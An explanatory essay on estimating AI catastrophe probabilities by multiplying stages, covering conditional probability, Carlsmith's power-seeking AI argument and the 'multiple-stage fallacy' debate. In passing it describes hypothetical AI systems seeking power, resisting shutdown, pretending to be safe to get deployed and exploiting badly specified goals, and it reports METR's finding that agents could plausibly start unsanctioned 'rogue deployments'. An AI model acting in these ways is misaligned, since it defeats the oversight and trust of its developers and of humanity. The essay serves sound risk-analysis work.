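# How to judge the weakest steps in multi-stage AI catastrophe scenarios

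## How a chained catastrophe estimate works

Many estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe start from a scenario divided into steps, or stages. An analyst judges how likely each step is, given that the earlier ones have happened, and combines these judgements into one number. In a chained scenario, the catastrophe happens only if every step does.

A simple chained scenario has three steps. First, by some chosen date, a company builds an AI system capable of seizing critical infrastructure and holding it against human opposition. Second, the system has harmful aims, meaning that it works toward outcomes its developers did not intend and most people would reject. Third, the safeguards around it, such as monitoring and the means to shut it down, fail. Suppose an analyst assigns these steps probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are made-up numbers, not estimates of the real risk.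 Multiplying them gives 0.03, or 3 percent.

Published work on AI risk often breaks a harmful outcome into conditions that must all hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three for a loss of human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) gives a simplified formula that multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) multiplies test scores for motive, capability and evasion of monitoring to produce a score rather than a probability, on the reasoning that risk is high only when all three coincide.

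### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The 0.3 in the example is a conditional probability. It is the probability of harmful aims supposing that the company has already built the capable system, and it may differ a good deal from the probability of harmful aims in AI systems generally. Write A for the capable system, B for harmful aims and C for the failure of safeguards. The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability in which B happens too:

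P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The chain rule follows from this definition:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

We can picture 1,000 equally likely futures. In 200 of them the company builds the capable system. In 60 of those 200 the system has harmful aims, and in 30 of those 60 the safeguards fail. The whole scenario therefore happens in 30 of the 1,000 futures. The chain rule gives the same figure by multiplying 200/1,000 by 60/200 by 30/60. The 200s and 60s cancel, leaving 30/1,000. The cancelling works the same way whatever the numbers are and whatever the steps are about, so the rule is exact for a chain of any length.

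If an estimate comes out wrong, then, the error lies either in the numbers or in the choice of steps.

A common error is to use a probability that leaves out the condition. Suppose that safeguards on the most advanced AI system of the day fail in 100 of the 1,000 futures, or 10 percent. Most of those futures contain no capable system with harmful aims, so the safeguards have little to withstand. An analyst who enters this overall failure rate, 0.1, gets a total of 0.6 percent. The correct figure is the failure rate against a capable system with harmful aims, which is 0.5 and makes the total five times higher.

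Choosing the wrong steps can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth step, that the company ignores an internal warning, and gives it a probability of 0.5. The product falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. That is correct for the narrower story, but the catastrophe can happen without an ignored warning, so 1.5 percent leaves out half of the futures in which the original three steps all happen. The estimate can be too high if the analyst omits a step that the catastrophe does need. For example, a system might get past its safeguards and still do only modest damage, so 3 percent would overstate the probability of catastrophe.

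The probabilities in an AI catastrophe estimate are mostly degrees of belief. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a manual for engineers who analyse system failures, introduces probability as a relative frequency, which is the share of trials in which an outcome occurs as the number of trials grows without limit. Nobody can repeat the arrival of advanced AI to measure such a frequency. The chain rule applies just as strictly to degrees of belief, but there is no record of past catastrophes to correct a bad one against.

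### Independence, AND and OR

Two events are independent when the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. P(B given A) then equals P(B), so an analyst can multiply the events' individual probabilities to get the probability that both occur. Separate tosses of a fair coin are independent. The *Fault Tree Handbook* contrasts them with an overheating resistor, which changes the chance that a nearby transistor fails.

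Wrongly assuming that steps are independent can make their product too high as well as too low. In the handbook's playing-card example, someone draws two cards from a full deck without putting the first one back. The chance of getting at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of getting at least one king is the same. Multiplying the two gives 0.022 for an ace and a king together. That is nearly twice the true figure of 0.012, because a card that is an ace can't also be a king. In the safeguards example, the product was too low because the steps made each other more likely.

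*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection, so if the estimate for one step is too low, the estimate for the other probably is too. Modelling such links is laborious because any two parameters might be correlated, and the number of pairs rises from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

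So far every step had to happen. This is an AND relation, also called conjunctive. An OR relation, or disjunctive one, holds when any one of several events is enough, and its arithmetic is different:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction prevents double counting. On one throw of a die, the chance of "a two or an even number" is 1/6 + 1/2 − 1/6, which is 1/2, since every two is already an even number. With many events it is easier to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract that from one. For independent events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

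P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five independent paths to catastrophe each have the original example's 3 percent probability, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. With twenty such paths, the chance is about 46 percent.

This result depends heavily on the paths being independent, but paths to an AI catastrophe often share a step. Suppose every path requires the same capable system, which has a 0.2 probability of being built, and each path has a 0.15 probability once the system exists. Each path alone still has a probability of 3 percent, since 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. If the paths are otherwise independent, five of them now give a total of about 11 percent, and twenty give about 19 percent, compared with 46 percent in the earlier calculation. Adding more paths cannot raise the total above 20 percent, because none of them can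 lead to catastrophe unless the system is built.

### A ceiling on the chain and a floor under the catastrophe

Probabilities never exceed one, so multiplying by another step's probability cannot raise the product. A chain can therefore never be likelier than its least likely step. In the example, the capable system has a probability of 0.2, so the scenario could not exceed 20 percent even if harmful aims and the failure of safeguards were both certain. A long chain can be much less likely than any of its steps. For example, ten steps at 0.9 each come to about 35 percent.

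The ceiling applies only to the chain, because the same catastrophe could happen by another route. A criminal group might direct a system that has no harmful aims of its own, or an operator might give control of a power grid to a system too weak to seize it. If such routes account for 20 more of the 1,000 futures, the catastrophe has a probability of 5 percent, of which the original chain contributes 3 percentage points. When other routes exist, the probability of one chain is therefore a lower bound, or minimum, for the probability of the catastrophe.

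This holds only if the steps are sufficient for the catastrophe and their probabilities are right. If the right probability for harmful aims were 0.03 and the analyst wrote 0.3, the product would overstate the chain's probability tenfold, and it might exceed the probability of catastrophe by all routes combined. The product is called a lower bound because the chain leaves out other routes, which doesn't mean the analyst chose cautious numbers.

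Real assessments can't model every route to catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, where the discussion suggested that many current methods "may essentially function as lower bound estimates of risk", since the chosen scenarios may cover only a fraction of the possibilities. They think such estimates are still useful for finding the dominant paths or comparing countermeasures, but less suited to deciding whether a system is safe enough, which requires knowing how bad the risk could be.

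### Three meanings of "weakest step"

People who question a chained estimate tend to look for its weakest step, but they can mean different things by "weakest." They may mean the least likely step, which has the lowest conditional probability, or the worst-supported step, which has the poorest evidence behind its number. They may also mean the step that could change the total most. This is the step whose plausible values produce the widest range of final answers when the other steps are held fixed.

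In the running example each meaning can pick out a different step. The evidence and the ranges below are as fictional as the estimates.

| Step | Estimate | Evidence | Plausible range | Total if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable system | 0.2 | A long and regular trend | 0.15 to 0.25 | 2.25% to 3.75% |
| Harmful aims | 0.3 | Many careful experiments with conflicting results | 0.03 to 0.9 | 0.3% to 9% |
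| Safeguards fail | 0.5 | One person's guess | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.8% to 4.8% |

The capable system is the least likely step, although its probability has the best support. The failure of safeguards has the weakest support, but its probability is already 0.5, so even certain failure would only double the total, to 6 percent. Harmful aims could change the total most. Doubling the probability of any one step doubles the total, so how much a step could change the total depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its range. That ratio is 30 for harmful aims and less than 3 for each of the other steps.

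In real estimates, the step with the weakest support will often also be the one that could change the total most, because an honest range around a guess is usually wide. In this example they are different steps. Studying harmful aims first would do the most to improve the estimate, but the number for the safeguards is the one to distrust. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) distinguish between using a risk model to find bottlenecks, where countermeasures can block a whole path, and using it to find the largest sources of uncertainty, where further testing would be most informative. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors look for steps that limit the whole path, and record the quality of the evidence and how far the estimate would shift if a critical assumption changed.

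### Why the arithmetic matters in practice

AI developers and regulators now have to produce or judge assessments of this kind. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report before deploying a frontier model, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written while the bill was pending, described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and noted that the bill set no particular standard for the disclosures. Jackson and colleagues find that authorities elsewhere, including in Europe, also ask for risk assessments but largely leave the method open.

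For one outside assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR judged that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust.

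Murray and colleagues go further and argue for attaching numbers. Their model is aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A regulator can enforce such a limit only with a numerical estimate to compare against it. They add that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to refute than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

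Analysts disagree about how to calculate such a number and how to use it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used stage multiplication in a report on power-seeking AI. Others use path counting, which starts from the OR formula, and argue that catastrophe is likely because many separate routes lead to it. Engineers often prefer a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes through AND and OR gates. Sceptics of all three methods accept that listing the steps can be useful but advise against relying on the final number.

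## The case for multiplying the stages

The best-known use of stage multiplication in the AI debate is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. He argues that because power is useful for almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to gain resources, avoid being shut down and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

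Carlsmith's argument is about APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help those plans. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

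| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
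| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent.

### His reasons for each number

The 65 percent for building APS systems is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. The report doesn't argue for it, and he invites readers to substitute their own figure. AI progress since 2021 is a reason to raise it, but even raising it to 100 percent would bring the product to only about 8 percent if the other premises stayed the same.

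He puts strong incentives at 80 percent because planning and understanding the world would help with much of the work people want AI to do. Training might also produce these abilities whether or not developers want them. The other 20 percent is mostly for futures in which collections of specialised systems do the work instead. He is wary of his own intuition that certain tasks require a planner.

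He spends longest explaining the 40 percent for difficulty. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, because developers select models for their measurable behaviour and don't directly control or understand their objectives. But his premise counts a system as safe if it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Developers can limit its abilities and monitor it, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires an unsafe system to look attractive enough to deploy. A system could do this by pretending to be safe, which he considers possible but fairly specific behaviour, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many other problems. However, developers might misjudge a very profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because their competitors are doing so.

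Carlsmith estimates a 65 percent chance of serious harm if safe systems are that much harder to build. He expects the least careful developers to go ahead and others to feel pressure to follow. He doesn't go higher partly because smaller failures may already have prompted a response, and partly because everyone has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith puts the chance that damage on that scale grows into disempowerment at 40 percent. He thinks the situation would look dire by then, but that the world might still respond effectively. He gives 95 percent to the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity.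 Someone could accept that AI systems will take over and still expect them to create a good future. Carlsmith thinks such a future is unlikely, but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

### How firm the 5 percent is

Carlsmith says these numbers are subjective and unstable. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he described how he arrived at them. He surveyed himself repeatedly over several weeks and looked at the medians and spread of his answers. He also asked himself whether he would rather win $10,000 if a premise were true or if he drew a red ball from an urn in which 70 percent of the balls were red. Someone who prefers the urn thinks the premise is less than 70 percent likely.

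When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Multiplication easily produces swings like these. If all six premises had the same probability, the total would be about 1 percent at 46 percent each, 5 percent at 61 percent each, and 40 percent at 86 percent each.

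He also treats the product as a lower bound, because someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. This doesn't cover other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves.

Two of his doubts apply to the argument as a whole. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he discusses AI risk with mostly worry about it already. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but only roughly.

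An appendix restates the argument to test whether the number or wording of the premises affects the answer. The shorter version has three premises: APS systems become feasible (65 percent), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35 percent), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20 percent). The product is 4.6 percent, which he again rounds to 5. The second premise gets 40 percent in the main argument. It is lower here because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying.

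Strictly, the three-premise total should be at least as high as the six-premise one, because it no longer requires strong incentives, and dropping a requirement can't make a scenario less likely. Instead it is half a percentage point lower. That gap is tiny compared with a range of 1 to 40 percent, but it shows that he judged the two sets of numbers separately and only roughly matched them.

The appendix also rephrases the premises so that readers estimate the chance that things go well. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (35 percent), if they become feasible but safe ones aren't much harder to build (65 percent), or if safe ones are much harder to build but no catastrophic disempowerment follows (80 percent). The total is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80, or about 95 percent. Carlsmith wanted to counter the habit of giving low probabilities to any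 claim to seem properly sceptical. The exercise is a weak check, as he admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises.

### His later estimates

By the 2022 talk, Carlsmith had raised his total to above 10 percent. He had become more worried about every premise from incentives to disempowerment, though he hadn't settled on new figures for them. Raising each of those four probabilities by just a fifth, to 96, 48, 78 and 48 percent, roughly doubles the total, to about 11 percent. He also said he was concerned that having many premises might itself push the total down, which is the concern behind what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy".

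Carlsmith was more worried still by November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future at "double-digit". He wrote that spending much of the year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe had made him more pessimistic. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking by AI systems. It is also a single overall judgement, so readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from faster AI progress and how much from doubts about safety. In 2026, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argued that a wiser civilisation would probably be slowing AI development considerably, and that the world should at least build the means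 to do so.

### What splitting the question achieves

Carlsmith estimates each premise separately, rather than guessing such an unstable total directly, mainly because he thinks this makes disagreement more productive. Two people who put the total at 5 percent and 50 percent can find where they disagree by comparing their probabilities for each premise.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Carlsmith's method pushes estimates too low, but he still filled in the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave the premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a combined probability of 77 percent. He and Carlsmith differ by only 20 points on whether the systems will become feasible, but by 60 points on how hard safety will be and 75 points on whether unsafe systems will disempower humanity.

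Their exchange about disempowerment narrowed the disagreement further. Soares argued that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world would rarely get a warning of that size. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been considering a closer link between the two premises, which would mean raising his 40 percent. They still differed over what a warning would achieve. Carlsmith imagined an AI system that killed 50 million people before an extreme effort stopped it, and he expected research bans and intense international coordination to follow. Soares agreed that this case might change minds but thought it very unlikely to arise. Their remaining disagreement was largely about how quickly AI systems will go from being able to do serious damage to being unstoppable.

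Splitting an argument into stages can help even if no one multiplies their probabilities. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, graded the evidence for three parts of a similar argument. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. One boat-racing program, for example, circled endlessly to collect points without finishing the race. Evidence that systems learn goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge later was sparser and open to interpretation. The theoretical arguments for expecting power-seeking were strong, but she found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. Some of these grades are now out of date, given newer evidence such as METR's 2026 findings on rogue deployments, but a reader can revise one without redoing the others because she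 graded each part separately.

A single overall guess can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to happen to produce the outcome. Carlsmith makes this point against people who would compress the argument into very few premises or forecast the conclusion directly. A bias in stage multiplication doesn't show that another method is better, and some claims do require many things to be true.

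### True conjunctiveness

Carlsmith's clearest example of a claim that should be split up is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The prediction combines several unlikely and almost unrelated events. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that arguments have a kind of "true conjunctiveness", and that good premises reveal all of it without exaggerating it. He thinks many confident forecasts about technology resemble the lightning prediction less obviously, because they depend on a string of details that the forecaster doesn't control.

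Other plans look just as detailed, but their steps are closely connected. If a chief executive lays out a specific path to success for a company, the steps are more likely to occur together, partly because the executive can push for each of them. Even the steps in the lightning prediction are connected, though less obviously. If you won the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction has some strange foresight, and take the prediction about the shark more seriously.

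When one underlying factor drives several steps, Carlsmith advises making that factor a premise. In his example, if Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination depended mainly on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should directly estimate the probability that he was one, while also allowing for the possibility that he could win without being one.

A made-up AI example shows what this does to the numbers. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. If they are incompetent, there is an 80 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and an 80 percent chance that such a failure grows into disempowerment. If they are competent, both figures are 20 percent. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. Working through each case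 separately gives a higher answer:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

The difference arises because the failure is evidence of incompetence. Once it has happened, the probability of incompetence rises from 50 to 80 percent, and that of disempowerment from 50 to 68 percent. An analyst who named competence as a premise would be much less likely to miss this.

Carlsmith suggests that incompetence of this kind and very rapid AI progress might link his own premises. But he doubts that all of them are linked, because the difficulty of making AI safe seems to him largely unrelated to when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. He therefore regards three premises as close to the minimum: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for different reasons. He also doubts that routes outside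 his six premises account for close to half the risk, since nearly any story of an AI takeover includes capable systems, large-scale damage and disempowerment.

However, this defence offers no procedure for finding how conjunctive an argument really is. Carlsmith calls this a matter of "discriminating taste", and two careful people could divide the same argument differently and get different totals. His three-premise and six-premise versions agree closely, but he wrote both and was trying to make them consistent.

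### Kaufman's defence

An earlier defence of the method concerned cryonics, the preservation of a body at very low temperature after death so that someone in the future might revive the person. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him by listing the many things that could prevent it and giving each a probability. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy, and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

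Kaufman agreed that the method can mislead people but denied that he had misused it. His probabilities were conditional, so the figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business, for example, covered only futures in which society hadn't already collapsed. The main route to revival was to scan his brain and run it as a simulation, and he had looked for other routes but found none likely enough to matter. He thought reviving his physical body was less than 0.1 percent likely, because the chemicals that protect tissue from freezing are so toxic. He said he wasn't looking for reasons to be sceptical, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

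He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps having happened and then adjust fully for what that would mean. He had tried to do so. For instance, he gave a low probability to his simulated brain being too expensive to run, because a society able to scan brains would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. He still saw the difficulty of adjusting as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

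Kaufman had also fixed a real mistake after a reader pointed it out. His first version contained so many catch-all entries for "other" problems that together they implied a 75 percent chance of failure for unspecified reasons. Six such entries at 20 percent each, for example, would give a 74 percent chance that at least one went wrong. He corrected this in a follow-up. An analyst can check any long chain the same way, by combining the probabilities of its vague entries and asking whether the total is believable.

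Kaufman also defended the method more generally, arguing that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to predict what share of people will get through a series of stages and become customers. In his experience these estimates do "pretty well", and much better than guessing the final share directly. That is some evidence that splitting can help, though he gave no figures and asked readers for more examples of success and failure. Predicting customer numbers is also easier than predicting AI catastrophe, because a business can count how many people drop out at each stage and correct its estimates, while Carlsmith had no past AI takeovers to check his against.

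## The case that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each. Multiplying the six chances gives one in 64, or about 1.6 percent.

By early 2016 Trump had cleared the first four hurdles. He still had to collect enough delegates and win the party convention. On Silver's figures he had a 25 percent chance of doing both, but prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied a 74 percent chance. Trump won the nomination.

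Yudkowsky's essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, first posted on Facebook while the race was still open, uses Silver's forecast to illustrate a general mistake. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number. Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. He thinks people who have learned to avoid it can overcorrect, and make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into stages.

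Events forecast at 2 percent should happen one time in fifty, so Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that Silver reasoned badly. Yudkowsky grants that a low figure might have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objects to the 25 percent that Silver's method implied after four successes. He traces such errors to three faults: failing to update on the earlier stages, treating optional stages as required, and avoiding extreme probabilities.

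### Failing to update on the earlier stages

Silver should have estimated each later probability on the assumption that Trump had succeeded at the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom Silver thought weak, trying to collect delegates the following spring. A Trump who had already won a string of contests would be a stronger candidate.

A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who clears each hurdle 90 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance that he is a weak one, who clears each 45 percent of the time. His chance of clearing the first hurdle is then almost exactly 50 percent, the figure Silver used. But a weak candidate would rarely clear four in a row, so after four successes the probability that Trump is strong rises from 10 to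 64 percent, and his chance of clearing the last two is 59 percent. Judged from the start, his chance of clearing all six was 6 percent, almost four times the 1.6 percent that comes from multiplying six 50 percent chances.

The error here comes from entering 50 percent six times, not from the chain rule, which gives the right answer if the analyst raises the probability at each stage. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which itself multiplies a long list of factors, identifies the same error in Silver's forecast and warns that people can use unconditional probabilities in place of conditional ones, by accident or on purpose.

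Knowing the rule may not be enough to apply it correctly, though. Yudkowsky argues that people update less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through it. A commenter on his essay applied this to Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which implied only about a 3 percent chance that Kaufman would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the commenter reasoned, there would probably be an explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival technology more likely. The commenter doubted that anyone could find and adjust for all such explanations in a list of about thirty probabilities.

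Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's six premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that the future usually surprises people. If it instead follows the first one or two stages that someone predicted, the thinking behind the prediction was probably at least partly right, and the later stages deserve more confidence too. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that one possible hidden common factor was that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". If Yudkowsky's early predictions came true, that would be a reason to trust his later ones, even if the predicted events were unrelated to each other.

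### Treating optional stages as required

Yudkowsky says he has often seen people multiply by the probability of a stage that the outcome doesn't require. He doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, since a candidate does need delegates to win the nomination.

Carlsmith's premises are less clearly necessary, which is why he calls his total a lower bound. When he asked Soares what risks they leave out, Soares pointed mostly to AI systems that people deploy unintentionally, along with a general category of strange events that violate one of the premises. Carlsmith added the case where safe systems are easy to build but people get it wrong anyway. He doubted that such cases came close to half the risk.

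His numbers can be used to estimate how much an optional premise could matter. He gives an 80 percent probability that there will be strong incentives to build the systems. If catastrophe were just as likely without those incentives, removing the premise would raise his total from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. The premise that making the systems safe is difficult could matter more, because he gives it 40 percent, which excludes more futures. If the futures in which safety is easy were a quarter as dangerous as those in which it is hard, including them would add 1.9 percentage points and bring the total to about 7 percent. The total would be several times higher only if the futures he leaves out were nearly as dangerous as those he includes, or more so.

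### Avoiding extreme probabilities

Even an analyst who conditions properly and lists only necessary stages may avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. Yudkowsky reckons that the markets' 74 percent in Silver's case must have come from something like a 90 percent chance that Trump collected the delegates and an 80 percent chance that he then won the convention. Out of context those figures sound rash, especially to people who have read that events forecast at 90 percent often happen less than 90 percent of the time. But anyone who refuses to use such high probabilities can push the probability of any event toward zero by adding stages, and Yudkowsky says a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to do so.

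Cautious estimates for each step therefore multiply to an extremely low probability for the whole scenario. The table shows how quickly the total falls as steps are added, and how probable each step must be for the total to stay at 50 percent.

| Number of steps | Total if each is 50% | Total if each is 80% | Each step's probability if the total is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 79% |
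| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 93% |

Soares worried that Carlsmith's report was mostly an exercise in this fallacy. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their total probability will drift toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6 percent for Carlsmith's six-step argument and 12.5 percent for the three-step version in his appendix. Carlsmith's answer of 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two figures (the square root of their product), which is 4.4 percent.

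The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith's probabilities ranged from 20 to 95 percent, so he was not simply choosing numbers near a half. If drift toward a half had controlled his answers, the three-step total should have been eight times the six-step total, but they were 4.6 and 5.1 percent respectively. This doesn't completely rule out drift, because he was trying to make the two versions agree.

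Soares also tested himself. He had given the three-step version a total of 77 percent and guessed that the six-step version would come out lower. His quick figures for the six premises were 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He concluded that he too had failed to make his later probabilities extreme enough, and said his real estimate was higher than either total. But rounding alone could account for the drop, because he was choosing numbers to the nearest 5 percent. If he had rounded each of the four figures below 100 down by 2.5 points, the unrounded six-step total would be 77 percent.

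Long chains can also give high answers. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, a 2026 essay whose title uses a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, works through eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason not to expect disaster. If each were a coin flip, the risk would be 0.05 percent. Multiplying the author's own estimates gave 37.5 percent in 2025 and 42.2 percent a year later. The 2025 figure fell to 3.38 percent only because he then applied a set of general discounts, including one for the failure of past predictions that the world would end. He now thinks that way of discounting was a mistake.

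Yudkowsky and Soares offer little evidence that most people drift toward the middle, beyond Silver's forecast and their own experience. The contrary evidence is also anecdotal and comes from two commenters on Yudkowsky's essay. One saw no particular sign that the error was common and worried more about people who are too sure of flimsy, oversimplified models. The other had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its top forecasters routinely broke questions into stages, with good results.

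Several commenters objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it could mean either that dividing an event into stages is itself a mistake or the particular errors that Yudkowsky describes. Readers who confuse the two can dismiss any estimate just because it multiplies stages. The commenters thought Yudkowsky had done this to Kaufman, whose estimate he ridiculed without showing which of its probabilities were wrong. His criticism of Silver is much stronger because he did identify the error.

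### Survival as a chain

Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of how things could go well and got a matching answer, but Soares thought this was no check on the original. The two versions agree because they are the same calculation, with one giving the chance of catastrophe and the other the chance of survival. In the restated version, any one of several things is enough to save humanity, so middling probabilities push the chance of survival up. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 7 in 8 with three steps and 63 in 64 with six.

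Soares proposed writing survival as a chain instead. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions 50, 75 and 60 percent. The chance of survival is then 22.5 percent, which leaves a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Soares did not endorse these numbers. He used them to show that the answer may depend on which outcome is assumed to require all the conditions, and that a careful forecaster should write out both chains and try to reconcile them.

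Carlsmith found the example helpful but did not accept that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This is the objection about optional stages, applied to survival instead of catastrophe. Treating optional conditions for survival as necessary can make an estimate of catastrophe too high.

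The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought it focused on the wrong question. The report covers how a catastrophe would come about, but Lifland found it harder to picture a world in which catastrophe has become very unlikely and stays that way. Lifland compared looking for such a world to playing a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions from which they can expect to win. One such position might be a world where the major developers have agreed to slow down and weaker AI systems help detect dangerous ones while safety research catches up.

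He expected Carlsmith's question to pull estimates down because it leads readers to imagine one system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. Lasting safety requires that nobody deploys such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of deploying one, the probability that at least one did would be 64 percent. The right probability for a premise such as "some deployed systems cause enormous damage" may therefore be very high, and readers will hesitate to go that high.

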